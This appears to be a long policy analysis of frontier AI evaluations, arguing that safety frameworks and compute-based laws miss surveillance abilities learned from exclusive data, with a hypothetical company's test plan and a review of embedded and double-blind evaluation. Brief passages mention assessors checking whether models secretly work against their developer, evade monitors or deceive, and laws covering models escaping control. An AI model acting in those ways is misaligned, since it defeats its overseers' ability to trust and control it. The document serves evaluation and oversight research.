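Frameworks also differ in whether they commit developers to capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability before judging it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds such commitments in seven, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but not xAI. Without elicitation, an evaluator can wrongly conclude that a model is unable to name a stranger when it is only refusing to.

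Developers revise these documents often, so the omission may not last. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy from February to May 2026, including one that changed the threshold for new biological weapons. A fifth followed in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking.

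### What system cards report

OpenAI tested geolocation as early as 2023. For the GPT-4V system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, it used public datasets to check whether the model could name the city where a photo was taken. OpenAI recognised that this ability could expose people who did not want to be found, but was somewhat reassured that the model was rarely more precise than the city. Anthropic's best models now place almost a quarter of Flickr photos within a kilometre of where they were taken, so that reassurance is out of date.

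The safeguard tests in Anthropic's recent system cards cover surveillance. In the multi-turn tests, a simulated user pursues a harmful goal over several messages. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did worse than Opus 5 in these tests on tracking and surveillance. Anthropic had updated the multi-turn tests for the earlier Sonnet 5 to keep up with new methods of misuse.

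Tests of whether a model will help with a harmful request don't measure what it could do if a user got around its refusals. Anthropic measured both willingness and capability for covert influence campaigns. To measure capability, it tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated campaign, and found it more capable than Opus 5. The same method would work for surveillance, by testing how well a model can identify people from anonymous posts and unlabelled photos.

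Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger thezvi, goes through its system card. The card starts with the tests that Anthropic's scaling policy requires, which cover biological threats, autonomy and alignment, and then turns to hacking, safeguards and the safety of agents. The policy has no threshold for surveillance, so it cannot require tests for it.

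Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and reports better vision. Anthropic attributed an earlier jump in geolocation ability partly to better vision, so Fable 5.2 may have become better at finding people without any change in the dangers Anthropic tracks.

OpenAI has focused on hacking. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concludes that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI had not placed any earlier model at its critical level for cybersecurity. The post's main headings cover hacking, safeguards, alignment and monitoring. Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to assess a new leading model, such as Gemini 4 Argon, for the dangers in the table before the model's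 first public release. Either company may also test geolocation or face matching, but neither framework requires it.

None of the location tests described here used the developer's own data. OpenAI used public datasets for GPT-4V, and Anthropic used Flickr photos and public tweets. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions user data, but only in describing how the model was trained. The card's safety results cover the dangers listed in the framework, and no test isolates what the user data contributed.

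### Anthropic's surveillance tests

Anthropic's September 2026 tests of account linking and geolocation are the clearest sign that evaluations are starting to cover more of these dangers. The tests measure a model's ability rather than its refusals, and Anthropic based them on the work of intelligence analysts, who first identify a person of interest and then locate that person.

Anthropic argues that the cost of such targeting protects most people more than secrecy does. Much of the data needed to trace someone is free online, cheap to buy or probably already in the hands of a hostile intelligence agency, and the main expense has been paying analysts to search it. If a model does that work cheaply, small groups can trace people they could not have traced before, and an organisation with a large archive can exploit records it never had the staff to read. This would make private data more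 dangerous as models improve, even if nobody trains a model on it.

In one test that goes beyond finding people, the models read simulated messages from protest movements and sorted the accounts' owners into targets, close associates of targets and bystanders. Mythos Preview did best and Sonnet 5 worst, but the models' scores were closer together than in account linking. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored about the same as Mythos 5 and Opus 5. A security service could therefore download a model that helps it decide whom to watch, and no developer could cut off its access.

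Anthropic's evaluation left out face recognition, voices and photos of rooms. It included no models from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, the developers with the largest archives of pictures and posts. It also restricted the models' searches in ways that a stalker would not.

Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift, or how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. The tests are also not part of its scaling policy, so no score on them would by itself require stronger safeguards. The company has added classifiers to detect and block misuse, but those it describes are for weapons development.

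### Which models the law covers

Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This helps explain why the laws concentrate on similar dangers. The laws also select models mostly by the computing power used to train them, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Rule | Operations | Main duties | Role of data |
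|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ | Documentation and a public summary of training content | None |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Dataset quality or size can help bring in a smaller model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | None |
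| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | None |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for some biological models | Report safety tests to the government | Lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences |

The EU's testing duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the "quality or size of the data set", the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users.

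Among the current laws in the table, only this criterion could cover a model because of its data. The annex suggests counting tokens but does not define quality or mention exclusivity. The Commission would also need to know about the data. The public training summaries are too coarse to reveal it, although the Commission can demand more information from a developer. A small model with one dangerous skill might still not qualify, because it would be compared with the most advanced models overall.

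Developers of models with systemic risk can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with EU law. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which under EU law include privacy. A developer could therefore choose to assess surveillance as well. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May for the EU and California rules, which names the same four dangers. xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

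California's SB 53 is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a thousand separate stalking cases would not count. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

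### Is computing power a good proxy for danger?

A rough formula shows how little a computing threshold reveals about data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A company could train a small model on the world's largest archive of street photographs without crossing the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk or California's compute threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Then training it once on all 280 billion Street View images, at 256 tokens each, would add about 72 trillion tokens and 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The total, about 4.2 × 10²⁴, is less than half of the EU's threshold and about 4% of California's.

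Supporters of computing thresholds regard them as a first filter. A developer knows how much computing power it plans to use before training starts, cannot easily hide a huge amount, and usually gets a more capable model by using more. A threshold also spares small companies the cost of tests that would almost always find nothing. Critics reply that better training methods keep lowering the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. A narrow model can also be dangerous at a tiny scale, as MegaSyn's list of toxic molecules showed.

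To address this second objection, the 2023 executive order set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than the one for other models. Nobody has set a similar threshold for models trained on photographs of streets or people.

The threshold probably matters less than the list of dangers for the largest developers' flagship models, because these models are likely to exceed it. It could matter a great deal for small models. In the 2024 and 2025 comparisons, Google's apparent advantage on street photos was largest among its small models, which are the most likely to fall below a threshold. Google has not published their training compute, so outsiders cannot check whether they do.

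### When a comparison with a safe model fails

Developers often give a less capable model a lighter examination. In a relative assessment, they compare its benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe and reason as follows:

if score(new) ≤ score(safe) on every benchmark, then risk(new) ≤ risk(safe)

The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad ability, with examples covering biology, software engineering and general knowledge, because they let a developer draw conclusions about dangerous areas without testing each one exhaustively. These conclusions are valid only if the benchmarks capture everything that makes a model dangerous. Because the benchmarks track broad ability, they are poor at detecting an ability that comes from unusual data and does not follow the general trend.

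An invented case shows the problem.

| Test | Model judged safe (%) | New model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72 | 70 |
| Biology | 61 | 60 |
| Software engineering | 55 | 52 |
| Back streets placed within 1 km (not in the suite) | 3 | 35 |

The new model identifies about twelve times as many back streets from photographs as the old one, but the developer concludes that it is no more dangerous because it scores lower on all three tests in the suite. The Frontier Model Forum says that models can perform alike on general assessments and still differ in narrow areas that matter for risk. It expects subject experts to notice these differences, but experts in biology or hacking are unlikely to ask about street photographs.

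Even a suite that includes geolocation can hide the difference between models if it reports only median error. In Anthropic's photo test, Kimi K3's median error was no better than Sonnet 5's, but Kimi K3 placed far more photos within a kilometre.

Updates to an existing model carry a similar risk. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance that could undermine the earlier case for safety. To decide, it considers characteristics such as the model's "provenance, size, modality, and performance on general capability benchmarks". Provenance could include the source of the training data or mean only which earlier model the new one came from. Suppose the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model above trained it further on one billion street photographs. Its size and types of input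 would stay the same, the computing power used to train it would rise by less than 2%, and its general scores might hardly change.

The EU's Code of Practice allows a comparable shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It adds the useful condition that the developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk. A new archive of private data could be such a difference, if somebody at the company recognizes that it could raise the risk.

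Anthropic's early policy assumed that dangerous capabilities grow with scale, and it required a safety margin meant to last until a model had been scaled up sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But a new source of data can add an ability without any increase in scale, and this kind of margin doesn't protect against that.

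### The case for and against a gap

People who think evaluations miss some of these dangers can point to how tests are written. Someone has to suspect that a model has an ability before writing a test for it. Outside evaluators want tasks that let them compare every developer's models, and they can build those tasks only from material they can obtain. Testing what a model learned from private video, for example, requires someone who knows what the videos show. Often only the developer knows, and it has little commercial reason to publish a test that makes its own model look uniquely dangerous.

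Testing what a model can do can reveal a dangerous ability whatever its cause, provided that a test for that ability exists and includes the places or people that the data covers. For example, if a model can find 40% of strangers' homes, an evaluator can call it dangerous without knowing what it was trained on. This is a good reason to test realistic tasks, since tracing an ability to its source is difficult.

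Suppose a geolocation test has 1,000 photos, of which 50 show residential streets that only one company has photographed. If the company's archive raises its model's success on those streets from 2% to 42%, the model places 20 more photos correctly and its overall score rises by 2 percentage points. That rise is smaller than the margin of error, which is 2.5 points for a score of about 20%, so the improvement would not be detectable from the overall score. Yet a stalker with a photo from one of those streets would be about twenty times as likely to find where it was taken.

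Others argue that surveillance should be left to privacy law. European law already restricts the use of personal data, and the AI Act bans building face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. A safety framework that tried to cover every harm could also lose focus on those that might kill thousands. The case for privacy law is strong for services like Clearview, because a regulator can order a company to delete a database.

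Privacy law offers weaker protection against an ability stored in a model's weights, because no one can yet reliably remove such an ability. EU law requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, but the assessment covers how the company handles the data, and the company can complete it without measuring whether its model can find a stranger's home. Privacy law is also unlikely to deter a stalker who already ignores criminal law.

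Surveillance can also do serious harm to many people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for China's army and security ministry, partly for surveillance and repression. Anthropic quotes this warning in its September report, but its scaling policy has no threshold for surveillance.

Current evaluations therefore leave a gap, but there is much less evidence that a dangerous ability has already gone undetected because of it. The comparisons involving street photos, written posts and hacking found little sign that training on exclusive data gives one developer's leading models a large and lasting advantage. The gap is most serious for models that search private data at run time, because none of the five frameworks would require testing what a model can find out about people once its developer connects it to their messages.

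## How should evaluation suites take account of where data came from?

Evaluators can test for abilities they would not otherwise suspect if a developer tells them what unusual data it holds. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that information about training data helps outside evaluators infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned and design tests to match. Its argument concerns dual-use topics, such as virology, which can serve both good and harmful ends. The procedure below extends this idea to exclusive data.

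| Step | Task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the data that the developer has and competitors lack | Charnock and colleagues propose telling evaluators about training data; singling out exclusive data is an inference |
| 2 | Name the harm that each holding could make easier | Inference from the CSIS definition of a dangerous capability |
| 3 | Write tests for those harms | Published for dual-use topics; an inference for maps, video and messages |
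| 4 | Run the tests with the tools and data that the product will have | Published proposal to tell evaluators about tools and data access; running the tests both with and without them is an inference |
| 5 | Compare the results with those of models that lack the data | Inference from the filtering experiments in biology |
| 6 | Repeat the affected tests when the developer adds or connects a new source | Inference from existing rules on retesting updated models |

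Evaluators need the fifth step to choose a remedy, since removing data helps only if the data produced the ability.

### A worked example with maps and home cameras

Corvane, a hypothetical company, runs a mapping service and sells doorbell cameras. It plans to release an assistant that answers questions about places and can search saved video from a customer's own cameras.

Corvane first lists its photographs of residential streets in 400 towns, video from customers who agreed to its use in training, and the address of every camera. For each item, the list gives the amount, the places and dates covered, the training stage at which Corvane used it, and whether the finished product can search it. Corvane leaves out its pictures of famous squares because tourists have posted plenty of similar ones. The address file is small and easy to overlook, but it could link a recognised doorstep to someone's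 home address.

Next, Corvane asks who might misuse each holding and what that person lacks. This leads to four tests.

| Danger | Test | Control | Result that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stalker has a snapshot but not the street | 1,000 new phone photos of residential streets, half of them on streets in Corvane's archive | The other half, and a rival model of similar general ability | 15% of photos from covered streets placed within 1 km, or a coverage effect of 10 points |
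| Someone has a photo of a face but not the address | Photos of 300 volunteers, half of whom appear in the training video | The other half | Three correct addresses |
| A former partner can log in to a camera but does not know a neighbour's routine | 200 questions about actors who follow scripted routines for two weeks | The same model without the video, and the rival with the same clips | Half of the questions answered correctly |
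| An intruder has one customer's login and wants to see other homes | Attempts to search video from other test homes | An account with no camera | Any success |

Corvane has to set these limits before it sees any scores, or it could move them to suit the results. The limits should reflect what an attacker can already do. If volunteers with a search engine and an hour per photo find 5% of the covered streets, a model that finds 15% would triple a stalker's chances. The evaluators use a version of the model without refusal training, and they run the street test both with and without web search.

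Suppose Corvane's model, without search, locates 30% of the photos from covered streets and 9% of the others to within 1 km, while the rival locates 11% and 8%. The coverage effect is then (30 − 9) − (11 − 8) = 18 percentage points, plus or minus about 6. Both figures exceed their limits. Corvane should postpone the release, keep the weights private, and train a small model without the street photographs to check that they are the cause. It could also restrict the assistant to naming the city, but the ability would remain in the weights.

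The questions about routines might call for a different remedy. Suppose the assistant answers 85% correctly with the video and 20% without it, and the rival answers 82% correctly when given the same clips. The three-point gap between the models is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that training on Corvane's video helped. Removing the video from the training data would probably achieve little. Corvane should instead limit what the assistant can search, for example by leaving passers-by out of the index, and alert everyone in the household when someone logs in from a new device.

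Such tests could invade people's privacy. Evaluators should not test a model's ability to find strangers on real strangers, which is why Corvane uses actors and volunteers. Employees who own its cameras could volunteer for the face test if they had agreed to the use of their video in training. The evaluators need to know who appears in the video, but they do not need to watch it.

These tests need not be expensive. The street test takes 4,000 attempts, for 1,000 photos, two models and two settings. At the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid for their web-searching agent, it would cost at most $16,000, plus the cost of taking the photos. Corvane should reserve retraining, which costs far more, for results that cross a limit. A developer with no unusual data could stop after the first step. Staff time may be scarcer than money, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers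 appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators, as companies in other industries do.

Publishing the tests could also help the people they are meant to stop. A stalker could learn which clues work from a set of solved photos, and which model to use from a high score. Corvane could publish its methods right away, keep the photos and prompts private, and hold back the scores until it has dealt with the problem. A publication deadline would stop it from hiding a bad result forever.

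If Corvane later buys a parking app whose users upload pictures of their cars, it should repeat the street test, because the pictures show new streets, but it needn't repeat the test on routines. Evaluators would find such changes more easily if developers kept every version of their public training summaries, as Blankvoort and colleagues recommend. They also want the EU's form to record whether a summary describes a new or a modified model and to link to the base model's summary.

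### What evaluators must be told

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three parts: access to the model, information about the model, and time. Information about the model includes its training data, the tools and settings of the finished product, and the developer's own test results and safety measures. The taxonomy has three levels of disclosure about training data.

| Disclosure | What evaluators learn about the training data |
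|---|---|
| Minimal | Which topics and sources the developer excluded, which dual-use topics it included, and which fields its later training covered |
| Substantial | How much of the data is dual-use, in which languages and formats, and how much of it got past the filters |
| Comprehensive | The make-up of the data in numbers, how the developer selected, filtered and generated it, and answers to controlled queries of the dataset |

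The paper then combines the three parts into access levels. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can query the model, including versions without safety training, and receive minimal information. At AL2, they can also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its answers, but they learn nothing more about the training data. They get a detailed breakdown of the data only at AL3, which also gives them access to the model's internal workings. As of January 2026, no leading developer appeared to have told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires.

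These packages are a poor fit for provenance-based tests. Corvane's evaluators could run all four tests with AL1 access to the model, but they would need information closer to AL3 because they have to know which streets and people the data covers. The paper allows developers to mix levels, so Corvane could offer simple access to the model together with detailed information about its data. The paper also suggests that a company worried about disclosing information could offer deeper access to the model instead. That would not work well here, because a model's internal numbers are not labeled with the archive they came from.

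Even the comprehensive level has no items on who held the data or whether a competitor could get it. Its items cover what the data contains and how the developer processed it. A photograph of an ordinary street also would not count as dual-use. Evaluators therefore also need the list from the first step.

Public statements seldom describe training data in enough detail to help evaluators choose tests. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 listed its sources as public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. An evaluator could not use those categories to choose even one test.

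Knowing what data a model was trained on also changes how evaluators interpret its results. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing graphics. The drawing looks less remarkable given that programmers have posted many TikZ animals online, which the model may have trained on.

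The same paper describes the conflict between developers and evaluators with sets. Let P_M be the information that a model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

which means that at least one item is in both sets. The problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to hide something that the owner needs. Corvane may want to hide which streets it trained on, and its evaluators may want to hide their test photos so that Corvane cannot train on them.

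Bucknall and colleagues say developers may keep training data to themselves because of competition, liability, the cost of assembling the data, the private material in it and data-protection law.

Evaluators can address much of the trade-secret objection by keeping their request narrow. They could send Corvane the locations of their test photos and get back one word for each, "covered" or "uncovered", so Corvane would not have to hand over any photographs. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies can also use confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, but they concede that an evaluator who works for several developers might carry knowledge from one to another.

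Liability is harder to deal with, because a confidentiality agreement would not necessarily keep a list of data holdings out of court. A developer that had used data without permission would therefore have good reason not to write such a list. An honest developer has less to fear, and privacy law may already require it to keep similar records of personal data.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

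In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, partly because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it. The argument also applies to exclusive data, because an evaluator who has only the model can't find out which employees may connect it to an archive.

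Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. Tests based on where data came from would need the same arrangement.

Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. They can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR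 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a report. Between August and October, METR staff studied how much Anthropic's AI progress had sped up, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

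Under such terms, an evaluator could report that a dangerous ability came from exclusive data without naming the source. Readers would learn about the danger but could not check whether the data explained it.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which OpenAI says include training data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage and describes most of the assignments in the table.

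| Assessor | Main question | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and do its monitors work? | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
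| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December; no results published on internal-only models |

OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so tracing an ability to a data source is outside their main purpose. Apollo Research will see relevant training data, but will use it to check whether training rewarded models for undermining their controls. OpenAI could widen an assessor's assignment to include investigating which data an ability came from, without setting up a new kind of programme.

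Publication rules would affect such an investigation. An evaluator looking for unusual data would probably begin by asking engineers which sources they used. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the group's right to explain the limits on its work as an essential part of the agreement.

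*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can also request redactions, although the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment for the work. If evaluators asked for a list of exclusive data on these terms and OpenAI refused, the public would at least learn of the refusal.

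Critics wanted assessors to have more access, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Their help is especially useful with exclusive data, because an outsider may not know that an archive exists. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

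### Double-blind evaluation

Google DeepMind has tried a different approach, which hides the model's weights from the evaluators and the test questions from Google, so neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, in partnership with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

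The pilot used Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service. It relies on hardware that isolates data even from the people who run the computer. An evaluation of this kind typically works as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and on which results may leave the machine.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
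3. The protected machine loads the program and issues a signed record that identifies it.
4. Each side checks that the record matches the agreed program and only then releases its key.
5. The machine decrypts the weights and the questions in protected memory, and the model answers.
6. The program releases the agreed results and nothing else.

This stops a developer from collecting the questions during a test and training its next model on them. It also lets governments use sensitive questions, for example about hacking, without showing them to a company. However, the pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to place some trust in Google's systems. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

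When the weights and the questions are both hidden, the signed record identifies the program that ran but does not show how the developer made the weights, including where the training data came from. Suppose Corvane's evaluators ran their street test this way and the model found 30% of the covered streets. Corvane could not have trained on those exact photos, because it never saw them, but it could have trained on its own pictures of the same streets. The score would not distinguish that from skill at reading clues.

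The evaluators could extend the method by adding a second private input. Corvane would encrypt its list of covered streets, and the program would compare the list with the locations of the test photos, then release one score for photos from covered streets and one for the rest. The evaluators could then measure the coverage effect without seeing the list, and Corvane would not see the photos.

However, a protected machine cannot verify that Corvane's list is complete. To guard against omissions, Corvane could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its training data before training begins. It would then need to prove that the list matches the data and that the weights came from that data. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle do this without revealing the data, but for a leading model they would take an enormous amount of computation. For now, an embedded evaluator who can inspect training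 records is the more realistic check.

### Would one broader suite be simpler?

Evaluators could skip the questions about data and give every model the same broader suite, with tests of geolocation, face matching, account linking and identifying authors. No developer would have to reveal its sources, an incomplete list of sources could not mislead anyone, and the results would be comparable across models. Anthropic's tests with photos and tweets show that one company can already run parts of such a suite on several developers' models.

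A common suite would also work well if general progress made the source of the data irrelevant, and the Street View results make that a serious possibility. Once every leading model can find the same back street, knowing who owns photographs of it no longer helps to predict which model is dangerous. If the comparison with a rival showed Corvane's coverage effect shrinking to nothing over several releases, its evaluators could drop that comparison and keep the street test.

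Data that a model reads at run time would remain important as models improve, because better models can exploit the same archive more fully. A common suite could measure how well a model exploits private data in general by including an invented mailbox and invented camera recordings. Evaluators would still have to examine each product to learn what data its model can reach and who may use the product.

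A common suite can also include only a few of the places that just one company has photographed. Evaluators could reduce this problem by including more residential streets and reporting results for each type of place, but without the developer's list they would have to guess which streets to include.

It is therefore best to give every model the broader suite and use the developer's list to decide which tests to add. Most developers would need few extra tests, though a company like Corvane would need several. The common tests would also partly protect against a careless or dishonest list. If Corvane failed to mention the pictures from its parking app and its model's score on residential streets jumped, the evaluators could ask what had changed.
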